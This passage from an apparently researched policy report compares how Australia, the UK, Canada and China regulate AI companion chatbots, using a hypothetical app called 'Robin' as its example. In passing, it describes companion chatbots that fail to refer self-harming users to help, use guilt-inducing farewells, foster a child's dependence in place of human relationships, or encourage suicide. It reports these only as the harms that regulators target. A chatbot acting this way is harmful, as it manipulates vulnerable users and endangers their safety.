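| Chub AI | No referral to help; no dedicated safety staff or moderators | Withdrew from Australia |
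| Nomi | No referral to help; no dedicated safety staff or moderators | Promised further age assurance |

These results predate the codes, so they are not evidence that any company has broken them. But some providers had done little voluntarily. Three of the four apps would not have given a referral to a user who told them about self-harm, even though referrals are the easiest part of a crisis protocol to build.

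The regulator's notices seem to have worked quickly, although Character.AI was also under pressure from American lawsuits and officials. Some of the changes are more useful than others. Chai's subscription requirement may keep out some children, but it does not check users' ages.

Complaint figures from the same report are a poor guide to safety. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm that breached its terms, while Nomi confirmed two. But Character.AI has far more young users in Australia, and Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit instruction in self-harm, so fewer of the reports it received could count as breaches.

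The regulator also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Only 8% had ever used an AI companion, but 79% had used a companion or an assistant. Of these users, 54% had done so for what the regulator classed as companion-type purposes, a broad category that includes advice about physical health. Still, 22% of these users had chatted about their feelings or challenges in their lives, which is a reason to regulate features and not just apps sold as companions.

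#### The Digital Duty of Care Act

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots, and allows fines of up to 5% of global revenue (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). Providers must assess their risks in writing every year (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). The Act also gives legal recourse to people harmed by a company's breach (Children of the Digital Age, *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm*, 2026).

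In October the House of Representatives amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the text, which says the material or conduct must also encourage or foster "a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships". Under that wording, Robin could tell a lonely boy that it enjoyed their talk, but probably could not tell him that he needs no other friends.

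The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calls the Act "authoritarian" and has promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that the Act's vaguely defined harms would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. Brat's objection has some force against a general duty covering every online service, but less against the chatbot amendment, which specifies both the conduct and the child's dependence.

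### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services, services that publish pornography and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 how the Act applies to chatbots. Sites where users create chatbot characters for other users are covered, which includes much of what Character.AI offers. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks with only one user at a time, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography.

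The example app falls into that gap. It could come under the Act if it added web search or let users publish their own versions of Robin. If it included explicit pictures, it would have to check users' ages. Purely written sexual role-play would not trigger that duty, because the pornography rules exclude text-only material.

In February 2026 the UK government announced that it would make all chatbot providers comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the duties would cover a companion chatbot that did this. They would do little about guilt-inducing farewells or months of growing dependence, which are legal. A provider should check how far ministers have carried out the plan before assuming that the Act doesn't cover its chatbot, because the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

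Device law may be the more immediate problem. In February 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on when a digital mental health tool is a medical device. This depends on whether the maker intends a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a mental health condition, and on how much the software does. Software that only displays a leaflet does too little to qualify, even if the leaflet is about depression. A chatbot that adapts its replies to each user's symptoms easily does enough, so whether it is a device depends on its intended purpose.

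Nightly chats for stress and loneliness probably still fall outside medical device rules, though narrowly, provided that the company does not aim them at people with a disorder. Concern about regulation was enough for Slingshot AI to withdraw Ash. The example app's provider should not claim in its British marketing that the app improves anxiety or depression unless it is ready to seek approval for a device.

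### Canada

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, a month before eight American states did. Families of shooting victims in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have brought their own cases against OpenAI in American courts. The province's suit shows that a Canadian province will sue a chatbot company without waiting for a chatbot statute. A judgment would bind only the parties, so it cannot directly change what the example app must do.

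Two Canadian federal bills that might have led to wider rules lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. One would have regulated high-impact AI systems, and the other would have imposed safety duties on social media services.

Providers therefore have to follow general law. Canadian competition and consumer law prohibits misleading advertising, so the claim "Robin truly cares about you" is as risky in Canada as in the United States. Health Canada excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle from its medical device rules, which helps apps for stress and sleep avoid those rules. The federal private-sector privacy law requires companies to get meaningful consent before they collect or disclose personal information.

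### What the example app would have to change

The table assumes that the app offers its present service to adults in each country. The entries are inferences from the rules above.

| Country | Main changes | What the app could keep |
|---|---|---|
| China | Complete a safety assessment; collect ages and emergency contacts; add two-hour reminders, a clean exit and a minor mode | Robin's memory and friendly manner with adults |
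| Australia | Block restricted material or check ages; supply crisis information; prepare yearly risk assessments under the new Act | Unlimited nightly chats for adults |
| United Kingdom | Avoid any sign of a medical purpose; prepare for duties on illegal content | Most of its present design |
| Canada | Correct misleading claims; obtain meaningful consent for intimate data | Most of its present design |

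Of the four countries, China would require the most work and is the only one that regulates how Robin ends conversations with adults. The provider could end conversations the same way everywhere at almost no cost, but it should make forced disclosures to relatives only in countries that require them.

### Watching for distress and keeping confidences

Software must analyse what a user writes to detect a suicide risk. According to the Australian findings, some companies failed to check prompts and replies. Character.AI responded to its notice partly by adding sentiment analysis, which classifies the emotional tone of text. A user may reasonably regard this feature as surveillance of her most private conversations.

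The conflict is milder when the check happens during the conversation and leads only to a message on the user's own screen. It is more serious when the provider stores the result, shows it to staff or tells somebody else. China's Measures require providers to protect privacy while identifying risks, and they restrict sharing conversations with third parties or training models on sensitive ones. But they also require the call to an emergency contact, with no express exception for a user whose contact is violent, or who named her husband at sign-up and now wants to leave him.

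Canadian federal law leaves more to the company's judgement. It allows but does not require a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits show that a provider that does not warn anyone may still have to defend that choice in court.

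UK data protection law treats a record that someone is suicidal as health information. The rule that allows such a record to be used to protect a person's life applies only if that person cannot give consent, and a user who is typing coherently usually can. The example app's provider should therefore ask for explicit consent to crisis detection when a user signs up, explain who might see the result, and delete the record once it is no longer needed. It could also let her name a person for it to call and change that choice at any time.
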